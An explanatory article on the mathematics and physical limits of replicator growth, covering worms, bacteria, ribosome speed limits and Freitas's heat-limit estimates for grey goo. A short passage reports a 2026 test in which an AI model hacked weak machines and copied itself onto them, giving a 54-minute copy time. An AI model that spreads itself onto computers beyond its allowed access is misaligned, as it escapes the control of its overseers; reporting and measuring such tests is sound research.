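# Physical and network limits on how fast replicators can spread

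## Growth rates, doubling times and the kinds of limit

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can in turn make copies. Examples include bacteria and computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. Engineers have proposed others, from lunar factories to nanomachines, and in 2026 researchers reported AI models copying themselves between computers in a test. Microbiologists, epidemiologists and security researchers all want to know how fast replicators can multiply and what slows them. They use much the same mathematics, because the arithmetic of copying does not depend on what the copies are made of.

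Replicators spread at very different speeds. In a rich laboratory medium, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, the figure from which Gibson, Wilson and colleagues start in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (2018). Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the Slammer worm, which spread across the Internet on 25 January 2003, infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before a bacterium would have divided once. But the worm infected only roughly 75,000 machines, perhaps more, while an unhindered *E. coli* colony starting from one cell passes that number in under six hours and keeps growing. An estimate of how fast a replicator can spread therefore has to include both its doubling time and the number of doublings there is room for.

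### From copies to a growth rate

Take a population of $N$ replicators. Each member makes, on average, $b$ working copies per unit of time. Members also drop out, through failure, shutdown, patching or lack of resources, at an average rate of $m$ per member. All such losses go under the name of removal. The growth rate is additions minus losses:

$$r = b - m$$

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, borrow this definition from population biology, where $b$ and $m$ are the birth and death rates. Since every member contributes its share, the population as a whole changes in proportion to its own size, and for a constant $r$ that leads straight to exponential growth:

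$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN, \qquad N(t) = N_0\,e^{rt}$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting number and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Setting $N(t)$ to $2N_0$ and solving for $t$ gives a doubling time of $\ln 2 / r$, or about 0.693 divided by the growth rate. A growth rate of 0.1 per hour means a doubling time of 6.9 hours. The doubling time does not depend on the starting number, so growing from one member to two takes as long as growing from a million to two million.

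When the growth rate is small, it is close to the percentage increase per unit of time. At higher values the percentage increase is noticeably larger than the rate, because growth compounds within the period. Gog, Thomas and Freiberger (2023) point out in *The growth rate of a disease* that a rate of 0.01 per day means about 1 percent more cases each day, but a rate of 0.35 means 42 percent more.

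Many authors instead use the e-folding time, $1/r$, in which the population grows 2.72-fold. It is 1.44 times the doubling time, and the two are easy to confuse. When Freitas and Merkle discuss self-copying space probes with a replication time of 500 years, they use that figure as $\tau$ in the formula $e^{t/\tau}$. This makes 500 years the e-folding time, so the probes double every 347 years. The difference compounds, and after thirty periods of 500 years the formula gives $e^{30}$ probes, about ten thousand times as many as the $2^{30}$ that a reader would get by taking 500 years as the doubling time.

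"One copy every 20 minutes" can describe two different processes. If every member takes exactly 20 minutes per copy and all start together, the population doubles every 20 minutes. If each member makes copies at random moments, averaging one every 20 minutes, the population grows at a rate of one per 20 minutes and doubles in about 14 minutes, because the early copies start copying early. Moore and colleagues estimate that each Slammer infection produced 7 more per minute and equate this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is the conversion for a fixed schedule. Slammer found its hosts by random search, and for random arrivals 7 per minute would give a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The table below keeps 8.5 seconds, which Moore and colleagues also report as the worm's doubling time in its first minute, plus or minus one second.

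### Thirty doublings

Ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024, so thirty multiply it by just over a billion. That is roughly enough to turn a single bacterium into a visible quantity of bacteria, or one running program into about as many copies as there are computers in the world.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, first minute | 8.5 seconds | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
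| *E. coli* in a rich laboratory medium | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| AI model copying itself in a controlled test | 54 minutes | 27 hours |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 7 months | 17.5 years |

The 54-minute figure comes from a test by Palisade Research, a US group. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that an AI model produced a chain of three successive copies on deliberately weak machines in 2 hours 41 minutes. The 54-minute figure is a copy time, the time one member needs to make one working copy. It is also a doubling time only if every copy goes on copying at the same pace and no attempt fails, which a single chain of three cannot establish.

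The chips in the last row are not replicators, since people build them, but the table includes them because AI models need them to run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates from chip sales that capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling every 7 months (90 percent confidence interval 6 to 8 months). Growth has since slowed. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time of newly added capacity at 9 months since 2024. At that rate, thirty doublings would take 22.5 years. At either rate, the supply of machines would barely grow while a program that doubled every hour was spreading.

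### Where the exponential fails

None of the replicators in the table would in fact complete its thirty doublings on schedule. Slammer could not have done so at all, because sixteen doublings of a single infected machine already give 65,000, and few vulnerable ones were left. A population that nears the largest number its food, hosts or machines can support, its ceiling, levels off. The usual model is the logistic equation, in which the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room that remains:

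$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is now the growth rate of an uncrowded population. While $N$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At half the ceiling, each member adds half as much as at the start, and at the ceiling growth stops, so the curve is S-shaped. Each copy of a randomly searching worm, for example, spreads more slowly as more of its attempts land on machines that are already infected.

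Under the equation, growth from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes 6.3 doubling times, however high the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the point at which growth levels off by only 3.3 doubling times, which is a little over an hour for bacteria growing at full speed. A large error in the estimated ceiling therefore causes a large error in the final number but only a small one in the date when growth levels off.

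Geometry can end exponential growth much sooner. If a factory on the Moon builds copies of itself from the ground around it, units with neighbours on all sides have no room for another copy, and only those at the edge of the settlement can add to it. The length of the edge is proportional to the square root of the area, and so to the square root of the population, $N$. When the rate of additions is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$, the population grows with the square of time instead of exponentially.

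Freitas and Merkle cite an example from Taneja and Walsh in which the population of square units after $n$ copying cycles is $2n^2 - 6n + 8$. This matches doubling from a single unit at the second, third and fourth cycles, which give 4, 8 and 16 units. Growth then falls behind doubling, with 28 units instead of 32 at the fifth cycle and 148 instead of 1,024 at the tenth. Reaching a billion units takes about 22,400 cycles. At 20 minutes a cycle, that is ten months, compared with ten hours for unrestricted doubling. Starting from many well-separated sites delays the slowdown, but only until the patches fill in.

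In three dimensions, the same effect makes the population grow with the cube of time. If the space probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, copying eventually outpaces the rate at which the outermost probes can reach new stars, and after that faster copying does not speed up growth. Computer worms mostly avoid this limit. Almost any machine on the Internet can contact almost any other within a second, so infected machines are not cut off from new hosts by infected neighbours, and growth can stay close to exponential until hosts or network capacity run short.

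A population declines when removals exceed additions. Its growth rate $r$ is then negative, and the same formula describes a population that halves at regular intervals. A young population can also die out by chance even if its growth rate is positive, because it has so few members that all of them may be lost before they make enough copies. If rates are constant and members are independent, the descendants of a single founder die out with probability $m/b$, where $m$ is the loss rate and $b$ is the copying rate. For example, a replicator that is copied twice as fast as it is lost has a 50% chance of dying out when it starts from one founder.

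### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists often describe spread by a different quantity, the reproduction number $R$, which is the average number of working copies that one member makes before its removal. *The R value and growth rate* (2022), the UK Health Security Agency's guide to its Covid-19 estimates, defines $R$ for a disease as the average number of secondary infections produced by a single infected person. If the rates are constant, a member makes $b$ copies per unit of time and lasts $1/m$ on average, so $R = b/m$. The population grows when $R$ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

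$R$ has no unit of time, so it cannot give a speed. Gog and colleagues illustrate this by comparing HIV and measles epidemics that both have $R = 2$. Someone with measles passes it on within days, but HIV can take months to pass from one person to the next. Measles therefore grows at 0.06 per day and HIV at 0.002 per day, giving doubling times of about 12 days and 347 days. Over a year, HIV cases would slightly more than double, while measles cases would multiply by about three billion if nothing stopped them.

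The reproduction number $R$ and the growth rate $r$ are roughly related by $R = e^{rT}$, where $T$ is the mean time from one infection to the next. Gog and colleagues call this formula crude because the exact relation depends on how those intervals vary around their mean. Both numbers matter for defense, because $R$ determines how much prevention is needed to stop the spread, while $r$ determines how long defenders have before the population is too large to handle. At $R = 2$, for example, blocking half of all copies stops growth, however fast the replicator spreads.

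### Four kinds of limit

According to Freitas and Merkle, a population that keeps growing exponentially needs plentiful material, energy and information, somewhere for its waste to go, no geometric constraint on where its members can sit or move, and freedom from excessive mortality. An estimate can consider these conditions in a practical order, starting with the copying process.

Copy time limits growth even when nothing else does, because a cell still has to duplicate its contents and a program still has to move its files. Failed attempts also slow growth, so the rate of additions per member equals the success probability (the chance that one attempt yields a copy that can itself copy) divided by the time an attempt takes.

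The next limit is inputs. A physical replicator needs energy and raw materials, while an AI agent (a running AI model with tools and instructions that let it act over many steps) needs computers and the money to rent them. The need to dispose of waste, including heat, is a limit of the same kind. The total supply of inputs limits how many copies can exist, and scarcity also slows each copy down. Gibson and colleagues estimate that *E. coli*, which doubles every 20 minutes in the laboratory, doubles only about every 15 hours in the wild, where it probably spends much of its time close to starvation.

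Reach covers finding the next host or free site and getting there. It includes the lunar factory's growth at its edge and the worm's search for vulnerable addresses.

At any stage, one of these three limits usually sets the growth rate, and this is called the binding limit. Suppose a replicator needs 20 minutes to copy itself and five hours to find a place for the copy. Halving the copy time shortens the cycle by only 3 percent, from 320 minutes to 310, whereas halving the search time shortens it to 170 minutes and nearly doubles the replication rate. The binding limit can change as the population grows, for example when hosts become harder to find as fewer remain.

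The growth rate is the copying rate minus the rate of removal, so raising removal by a given proportion has more effect when the two rates are already close. If each member makes one copy a day and losses are 0.1 a day, raising losses by a fifth only lowers the growth rate from 0.9 to 0.88 a day. If losses are already 0.9 a day, the same proportional increase turns growth of 0.1 a day into a decline of 0.08.

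## How fast the copying machinery can run: bacteria

Bacteria are the easiest replicators for calculating a copy time from the parts that do the copying, because biologists have counted most of the molecules in an *E. coli* cell and timed many of them at work. The most important part is the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining amino acids into a chain in the order that a gene specifies. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 50 proteins and three RNA molecules, and other ribosomes make those proteins. Each daughter cell needs a full set of ribosomes, so in the long run a cell can double only as fast as its ribosomes do.

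### The ribosome speed limit

The proteins of one *E. coli* ribosome contain 7,536 amino acids (Kostinski and Reuveni, 2020, *Ribosome Composition Maximizes Cellular Growth Rates in E. coli*). A working ribosome adds between 12 and 22 amino acids per second, depending on how well fed the cell is. At 17 per second, it needs 7.4 minutes to make the proteins for another ribosome, and at 20 per second it needs 6.3 minutes. This is usually rounded to 7 minutes, which *The selfish ribosome* (2026) describes as setting the hard limit on bacterial growth.

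Imagine a cell that contains nothing but ribosomes, all of them working. If each adds $k$ amino acids per second and a new ribosome needs $L$ of them, the number of ribosomes $R$ grows as

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{k}{L}\,R$$

One ribosome needs $L/k$, or 6 to 7 minutes, to make another's proteins. Because the growth rate is $k/L$, this is an e-folding time. The doubling time is 0.693 times as long, or 4.4 to 5.1 minutes. It is shorter because many ribosomes work on different proteins at once, so new ribosomes appear continuously and start work immediately. Many authors nevertheless give 7 minutes as the shortest possible doubling time, including Belliveau, Chure and colleagues in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (2021). The difference hardly matters for *E. coli*, which never comes near either figure, but it matters for the fastest species.

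Adding ribosomes does not lift this limit. Doubling their number doubles the cell's capacity to make protein, but it also doubles the number of ribosomes the cell must copy before it divides. By contrast, a cell short of membrane can make more of the enzymes that produce it. Belliveau and colleagues calculate that increasing one such slow enzyme tenfold, from 4,000 copies to 40,000, would add only about 1 percent to the cell's roughly 3 million proteins. Only a faster or smaller ribosome would shorten the time needed to copy the ribosomes. The same calculation, size divided by building speed, gives a minimum copy time for any machine that must build its own replacement piece by piece, including the hypothetical nanomachines that Freitas compared with bacteria.

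### From 5 minutes to 20

A cell made only of ribosomes could not feed itself. Real cells also need proteins that take in sugar, extract energy from it, make amino acids and build the cell wall, and the ribosomes have to make all of these as well. If a fraction $\phi$ of protein production goes into ribosomal proteins and a fraction $f$ of the ribosomes are active, the limit becomes

$$r \le \frac{k\,\phi f}{L}$$

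In the richest medium that Kostinski and Reuveni consider, ribosomal proteins make up 23.1 percent of all protein and about 85 percent of ribosomes are active, so only a fifth of the ribosomes' full capacity goes to making more ribosomes. At 22 amino acids per second, the formula gives a growth rate of 2.1 per hour, or a doubling time of 20 minutes, which matches the measured value.

A cell on poorer food has to make more of its own ingredients, so it devotes more of its protein to the enzymes that do this and less to ribosomes. The ribosomal share falls as low as 7.8 percent, and each ribosome slows to 12 amino acids per second. Together these give a doubling time of about 110 minutes.

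Belliveau and colleagues use a simple model to show why a cell short of food cannot grow faster by making more ribosomes. Ribosomes use up amino acids, and if there are more ribosomes than the supply can support, each one slows down. Beyond a certain number, extra ribosomes lower the growth rate. The number that gives the fastest growth therefore depends on the food supply and rises as the supply improves.

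At low growth rates, ribosome content is no longer proportional to growth rate, and cells hold more ribosomes than they use. Belliveau and colleagues cite measurements in which the fraction of ribosomes that are active drops sharply below a growth rate of about 0.75 per hour, although Kostinski and Reuveni treat this fraction as constant. The idle ribosomes may help a cell recover quickly when food returns.

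### The second loop

Protein is only a third of a ribosome's mass. The rest is RNA, which ribosomes cannot make. Another machine, RNA polymerase, copies it from DNA. Kostinski and Reuveni therefore add a second loop, in which ribosomes make polymerases and polymerases make the RNA for new ribosomes.

Suppose each ribosome produces polymerases at a rate $a$, and each polymerase produces complete sets of ribosomal RNA at a rate $c$. If $P$ is the number of polymerases, then

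$$\frac{dP}{dt} = aR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = cP$$

When both populations grow at the same rate $r$, the equations become $rP = aR$ and $rR = cP$, and multiplying them gives $r = \sqrt{ac}$. The loop's e-folding time is therefore the geometric mean of the times its two steps take.

A set of ribosomal RNA is 4,566 units long and a polymerase adds 85 units a second, so a polymerase that did nothing else could make a set in under a minute. But even at the top of the measured ranges, only 31 percent of polymerases are active and 65 percent of those are making ribosomal RNA, so the average polymerase takes 4.4 minutes per set. Ribosomes make polymerases much more slowly. Polymerases account for at most 1.66 percent of the cell's protein, so an average ribosome would take about three hours to make one polymerase's worth. The geometric mean of 4.4 minutes and three hours is 29 minutes, and multiplying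 that by 0.693 gives a doubling time of 20 minutes again.

Increasing the ribosome's share of protein lengthens the first loop, while increasing its share of RNA lengthens the second. Kostinski and Reuveni calculated the growth limits set by both loops for *E. coli* in six growth media, using hypothetical ribosomes of varying composition. In every medium, growth was fastest when the ribosome was about one-third protein, as it is in real *E. coli*. They conclude that this composition maximizes growth, and in a commentary, *Speed Limit for Cell Growth* (2020), Klumpp takes the result as a sign of careful tuning.

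Some of the agreement is expected whether or not evolution tuned the ribosome's composition. In a steadily growing cell that wastes little ribosomal protein or RNA, both loops have to run at the cell's growth rate, so the two calculated limits should meet close to the real composition. Mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of animal and plant cells, provide better evidence for tuning. Their ribosomes probably descend from bacterial ones but no longer make their own proteins, and they have become rich in protein. Kostinski and Reuveni consider this suggestive and propose testing the idea by evolving engineered ribosomes in the laboratory.

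### Whether anything else is slower

Another process might limit a cell's growth before its ribosomes do. Belliveau and colleagues looked for one by combining four sets of measurements, covering about 4,000 *E. coli* proteins at 36 growth rates. For each process, they estimated how much material a cell needs in order to double and how fast one enzyme or other molecular machine can supply it. They divided the amount by the rate and by the time available to get the number of machines required, and compared this with the number found in cells. The table gives their estimates for a cell that doubles every 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes.

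| Process | Needed for one doubling | Speed of one machine | Machines required | Found in cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon uptake | 10 billion atoms | 1,200 per second | 2,000 | Several times more |
| Membrane lipids | 20 million molecules | 1 per second | 4,000 | About as many |
| Cell wall | 5 million units | 2 links per second | Hundreds | About as many, but the data sets disagree |
| Energy | 5 billion ATP molecules | 300 per second | 3,000 | About as many |
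| Protein | 1 billion links | 15 per second | 10,000 ribosomes | About as many |

ATP is the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and building protein uses about 80 percent of the supply. ATP is mostly made on the cell's inner membrane. At the growth rates observed in *E. coli*, demand is about a tenth of what a membrane packed with the right machinery could produce. Energy could in principle run short in faster-growing cells because they are larger, and demand grows with the cell's volume while the membrane grows only with its surface.

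Slow DNA copying need not mean a long doubling time if rounds of copying can overlap. In *E. coli*, about 70 minutes pass between the start of copying and the division of the cell, but the cells can divide every 20 minutes because they start new rounds of copying before earlier ones finish. At that pace, an average cell has about 11 copies of the point on the chromosome where copying begins, and each daughter inherits DNA that is already partly duplicated.

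Belliveau and colleagues conclude that no single process is the bottleneck. The cell has roughly as many of most machines as its growth rate requires, with little to spare, and it grows faster by making more of nearly all of them together. Ribosome production differs only in setting a firm upper limit on growth rate, which the cell cannot raise by making more ribosomes. In the terms used earlier, *E. coli* has no single binding limit inside the cell, because if one process sped up, another would soon limit growth. However, the estimates are only accurate to about a factor of ten, so a process could have two or three times the capacity it needs without this being detected.

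Ribosomal RNA production comes closest to being an exception, at the highest growth rates. The *E. coli* chromosome has seven sets of ribosomal RNA genes, and each set can produce enough RNA for about one ribosome per second. Overlapping rounds of DNA copying give the cell extra copies of these genes, but above a growth rate of about 1 per hour it still has to transcribe them at nearly the maximum rate.

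### The fastest bacteria

*Vibrio natriegens*, a harmless bacterium from salt-marsh mud, is usually cited as the fastest-growing bacterium. *Pseudomonas natriegens, a marine bacterium* (Eagon, 1962) reported its doubling time as 9.8 minutes at 37 °C in a rich broth with added sea salt. The review *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 9.4 to 25.1 minutes across later work. The slowest time came from cells given only glucose and minerals, so they had to make their own amino acids. Times under 10 minutes come from rich media and last only for short periods, according to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*.

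*V. natriegens* has at least 13 sets of ribosomal RNA genes, compared with seven in *E. coli*. It also has more ribosomes per cell, about 115,000 at a growth rate of 4 per hour, compared with 70,000 in *E. coli* at 2 per hour. That is 64 percent more ribosomes for twice the growth rate, so the ribosomes must also work faster or have less other protein to make. If its ribosomes were as large as *E. coli*'s and each added 20 amino acids per second, a cell doubling every 9.4 minutes would use almost half of its protein-making capacity to copy its ribosomes.

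*Clostridium perfringens*, a common cause of food poisoning, may be faster still. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists a doubling time of 6.3 minutes, plus or minus 0.4, from experiments that Labbe and Huang published in 1995. They grew the bacteria at 43 °C, and warmth speeds up growth. *An update on the human and animal enteric pathogen Clostridium perfringens* gives doubling times of 8 to 12 minutes at that temperature and 12 to 17 minutes at 37 °C. *V. natriegens* is clearly faster at 37 °C.

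The measured doubling time of 6.3 minutes is shorter than a 7-minute limit would allow, but longer than the limit of 4 to 5 minutes. If ribosomes add 20 amino acids per second, the cell would have to devote about 70 percent of its capacity to ribosomes to double that fast. Either ribosomes run much faster at 43 °C or the measurement is too low, but Labbe and Huang found a similar doubling time, 6.6 minutes, in ground beef.

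### Outweighing the Earth in 44 hours

If a single *E. coli* cell and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would weigh as much as the Earth after about 44 hours. A cell has a volume of about one cubic micrometre and about the density of water, so it weighs about $10^{-15}$ kilograms. The Earth weighs $6 \times 10^{24}$ kilograms, which is $6 \times 10^{39}$ times as much. Since $2^{132}$ is about $5.4 \times 10^{39}$, the cells would need just over 132 doublings to match it.

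In this calculation, the colony weighs about a gram after 13 hours, about a tonne after 20, and 4,700 tonnes after 24, with 60 doublings still to go. The calculation wrongly assumes that the bacteria keep doubling every 20 minutes, which they can do only while every cell has rich food.

In a laboratory vessel, growth at that pace ends within a day. Brückner and colleagues report that *V. natriegens* can reach 60 grams of dry cells per litre when fed glucose continuously. If each cell has a dry weight of 0.3 trillionths of a gram, as is typical for *E. coli*, a single cell in a one-litre vessel would reach that density after about 47 doublings, or 16 hours at 20 minutes per doubling. Oxygen can run short even sooner. A gram of *V. natriegens* takes up more than twice as much oxygen per hour as a gram of *E. coli*. In large industrial tanks, the rate at which oxygen can enter the liquid often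 limits growth, and when it does, faster copying machinery would not increase how much grows.

### Doubling times outside the laboratory

Watching bacteria divide in their natural surroundings is nearly impossible, so Gibson and colleagues estimated their division rates from mutations. They divided the number of mutations a species gains per year in the wild, measured from samples collected over time, by the number it gains per generation in laboratory experiments. *E. coli* gains $1.44 \times 10^{-7}$ mutations per DNA position per year and $2.54 \times 10^{-10}$ per generation, which gives about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours. Both rates were available for five species.

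| Species | Shortest doubling time in the laboratory | Estimated doubling time in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| *Escherichia coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours |

Bacterial doubling times are longer in the wild than in the laboratory, by a factor that ranges from less than two for *V. cholerae* to fifty for *Salmonella*, so no single correction factor works for all species. Gibson and colleagues combined data from many more species and estimated a median doubling time in the wild of about 7 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.4 to 14.2 hours. The median in the laboratory is 3 hours.

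These estimates assume that bacteria mutate at the same rate per generation in the lab and in the wild. Stress probably raises the rate in the wild, which would make the true doubling times longer. Natural selection has the opposite effect because it removes harmful mutations before they can be counted. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this makes their doubling times about 37 percent too long. For *P. aeruginosa*, researchers independently estimated a doubling time of 1.9 to 2.4 hours by measuring the ribosome content of cells from a patient with cystic fibrosis, since ribosome content is linked to growth. This agrees with the 2.3 hours estimated from mutations.

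A doubling time of 15 hours in the wild is also an average. It could describe a cell that grows slowly all the time or one that divides rapidly when it has food and then stops until more arrives. Some species grow slowly even with a steady supply of food. The leprosy bacterium takes 300 to 600 hours to double in the footpads of mice, and Belliveau and colleagues mention natural microbes that may double only once a year.

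Slow division alone does not keep bacterial numbers down. At one doubling every 15 hours, the descendants of a single *E. coli* cell would outweigh the Earth in 83 days. The mutation clock measures the rate of division but not the rate of loss. In a population of constant size, the two rates are equal. Earlier researchers used the quantities of bacteria in the gut and faeces to estimate that gut bacteria double every 5.8 hours in mice, 17 hours in guinea pigs and 48 hours in hamsters, assuming that none die inside the animal. At the mouse rate, about 12 percent of the bacteria must leave the gut every hour for their number to stay constant.

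## Energy, materials and heat: Freitas's estimate for nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, factories smaller than a living cell that would build things, including more assemblers, by putting atoms in place. In his arithmetic, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, an assembler of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a fast bacterium takes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one assembler would have become 68 billion, and in less than a day the assemblers would weigh a ton. Drexler warned that tough replicators, able to live on almost anything and so far less limited by food than any bacterium, could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

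No one has built an assembler, and Robert Freitas points out in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”* that the danger depends on an assumption that such machines would work reliably enough at room temperature. But the scenario is simple enough that we can use physics to learn something about its speed even without a design. Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt in April 2000, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He uses the word ecophagy for replicators consuming the biosphere to make copies of themselves. He starts with the copy time and then adds travel, materials and waste heat.

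### Copying with nothing in the way

The smallest machine that Freitas thinks could copy itself has about 70 million atoms. It consists of two robot arms of 4 million atoms each, a simple computer, and the structure, power supply and controls around them. Each arm places about a million atoms per second, so one arm could place all 70 million in 70 seconds and two arms could do it in 35. Freitas's estimate of about 100 seconds per copy therefore leaves some time for other work. Dividing size by building speed also gives the ribosome's limit. The speed assumed for the arms is very high compared with that of a ribosome, which adds only about 300 atoms per second.

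Faster arms might cut the copy time to one second, but Freitas thinks this is probably unachievable. Fast arms give off much more heat, and hot machines make more mistakes. He cites a force sensor that misreads 0.2 percent of the time at 300 K (27 °C), 3 percent at 500 K and 16 percent at 1,000 K. Each misreading could spoil a copy, so beyond some speed the extra failures would cancel the gain.

Freitas puts the carbon in all living things at $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms. He assumes that life, like the human body, is 23 percent carbon by weight, which gives a total biomass of about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms. The machines would consist largely of carbon, so he caps their total mass at 23 percent of the biomass, or $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms. He uses the 100 seconds as an e-folding time, $\tau$. Starting from a single machine of $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ kilograms, reaching the cap takes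 $\ln(1.2 \times 10^{15} / 1.7 \times 10^{-18})$, or 76, of these periods, which is 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

The population then doubles every 69 seconds. Growth that fast requires each part of an unfinished machine to start working as soon as it is built. Freitas expects that in most designs a machine will start working only when it is complete. The population then doubles every 100 seconds, and the same growth takes 109 doublings, or three hours. This doubling time is 44 percent longer, a difference Freitas describes as slightly slower growth.

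The machines would attack living things because these supply both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock is only 0.03 percent carbon, and its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas published nanomachine designs need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. A square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter with about $10^8$ joules of usable energy, roughly what it receives in ten days of good sunshine. Burning the whole biosphere would use up about 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so oxygen would not run short.

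### Travel and scarce elements

Two hours is too short for anything carried by the wind to cross an ocean. Freitas assumes that machines this small would drift at about 10 metres per second, the mean speed of the wind. If they start from $N$ evenly spaced places on a planet of radius $R$ and move at speed $v$, the time to cover the surface is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{1}{v}\sqrt{\frac{4\pi R^2}{N}}$$

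Travel from a single starting place would take 26 days, 300 times as long as the copying. Travel would then limit the speed of the spread, and most of the growth would happen at the edge of the population, as in the lunar factory. But travel time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of starting places, so it would be under three days with a hundred places and about 40 minutes with a million. Freitas concludes that travel alone would not prevent a very fast conversion.

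Living matter also contains too little of some elements that the machines would need. Published designs for diamond-like machinery contain between 3.65 and 7.98 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body contains 0.2 percent. A machine would have to process between 19 and 41 times its own weight in living matter to collect enough sulphur. Freitas lengthens the copy time by the same factor, which at worst turns 100 seconds into 68 minutes and two hours of growth into three and a half days. A shortage of nitrogen could slow copying up to 19-fold, and a shortage of phosphorus up to 13-fold. Freitas expects careful design to avoid most of the shortages of nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine. His factor for nitrogen also doesn't count the air, which is mostly nitrogen.

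Scarce elements also limit the total mass of machines that could be built. If the machines were 3.65 percent sulphur, all the sulphur in living things would be enough for machines weighing about a twentieth as much as the biosphere. Sulphur for any more machines would have to come from soil and rock.

### The heat limit

None of these obstacles adds more than a few weeks. Freitas considers waste heat the most restrictive of them. Drexler had estimated that ordinary chemical methods would give off about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of machinery built, five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. At that rate, a kilogram of machines that reproduces its own mass every 100 seconds gives off a million watts.

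The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. According to the Stefan-Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature $T$. When the planet is neither warming nor cooling, the heat from the machines and the heat from the Sun add up to what the surface radiates:

$$P_{\text{machines}} + P_{\text{Sun}} = 4\pi R^2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

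Here $\sigma$ is a constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Freitas uses $\varepsilon = 0.97$, the value for soot. With the Earth's radius of 6,370 kilometres, the right-hand side is $2.8 \times 10^7\,T^4$ watts. Sunlight supplies $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ watts, which by itself would hold the surface at 281 K.

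At 300 K the surface radiates $2.27 \times 10^{17}$ watts, so the machines can add another $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts. That is about 4,000 times humanity's rate of energy use in 1998, based on the figure in Freitas (1999), *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Freitas takes the heat from the machines' final doubling to be 100 MJ per kilogram of biomass, or $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules in all. Releasing that heat at $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts takes $10^7$ seconds, or nearly four months.

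The table converts some of Freitas's results for other temperatures and energy costs into everyday units.

| Surface temperature | Room for extra heat | Last cycle at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | $1 \times 10^{16}$ watts | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | $4 \times 10^{17}$ watts | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

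Machines that give off a million watts per kilogram would reach the heat limit of $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts at a total mass of $5 \times 10^{10}$ kilograms, only 0.001 percent of the biomass. An unhindered population would grow to that mass in an hour and 50 minutes. From then on, if the surface is to stay at 300 K, the machines together can build only about 500,000 tonnes of new machinery per second, however many there are. Growth becomes linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

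About 17 doublings remain at that point. Each takes twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier ones together take about as long as the last, and the total is about twice the last doubling time. Freitas therefore estimates $2 \times 10^7$ seconds, or roughly 7 months.

Freitas's best-known figure, 20 months, is for a population that warms the Earth by only 4 °C, which he took to be near the smallest warming that climatologists would notice immediately. He does not show the calculation, but 20 months matches the length of the last doubling alone at 285 K. Including the earlier doublings, as the 7-month figure does, would make it more than three years.

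Once heat limits the machines' growth, their copy time hardly matters. If they took 1,000 seconds to copy themselves instead of 100, heat would begin to limit them at 0.01 percent of the biomass, after 19 hours instead of two, and the conversion would still end about seven months later.

### How far the months can move

The 7-month estimate is proportional to the energy needed per kilogram, the least certain number in the calculation. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram is for methods designed without special effort to save energy. He also argued that nearly reversible steps might need only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, close to the energy of random thermal motion. In that case, the heat limit at 300 K would not slow replication until the machines made up 1 percent of the biomass, and the rest of the conversion would take under six hours. Freitas knew of no design that could come near that efficiency,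 and he doubted that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than enzymes, which have been evolving for billions of years.

Freitas estimates that plants spend about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, which is already less than 100 MJ. A month after the paper appeared, Hal Finney, a software developer, took up this point in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to the Extropians mailing list (Finney, 2000). He argued that machines meant to stay hidden would be designed to produce little heat, and that at 10 MJ per kilogram, modestly better than plants, the 7 months would shrink to about three weeks.

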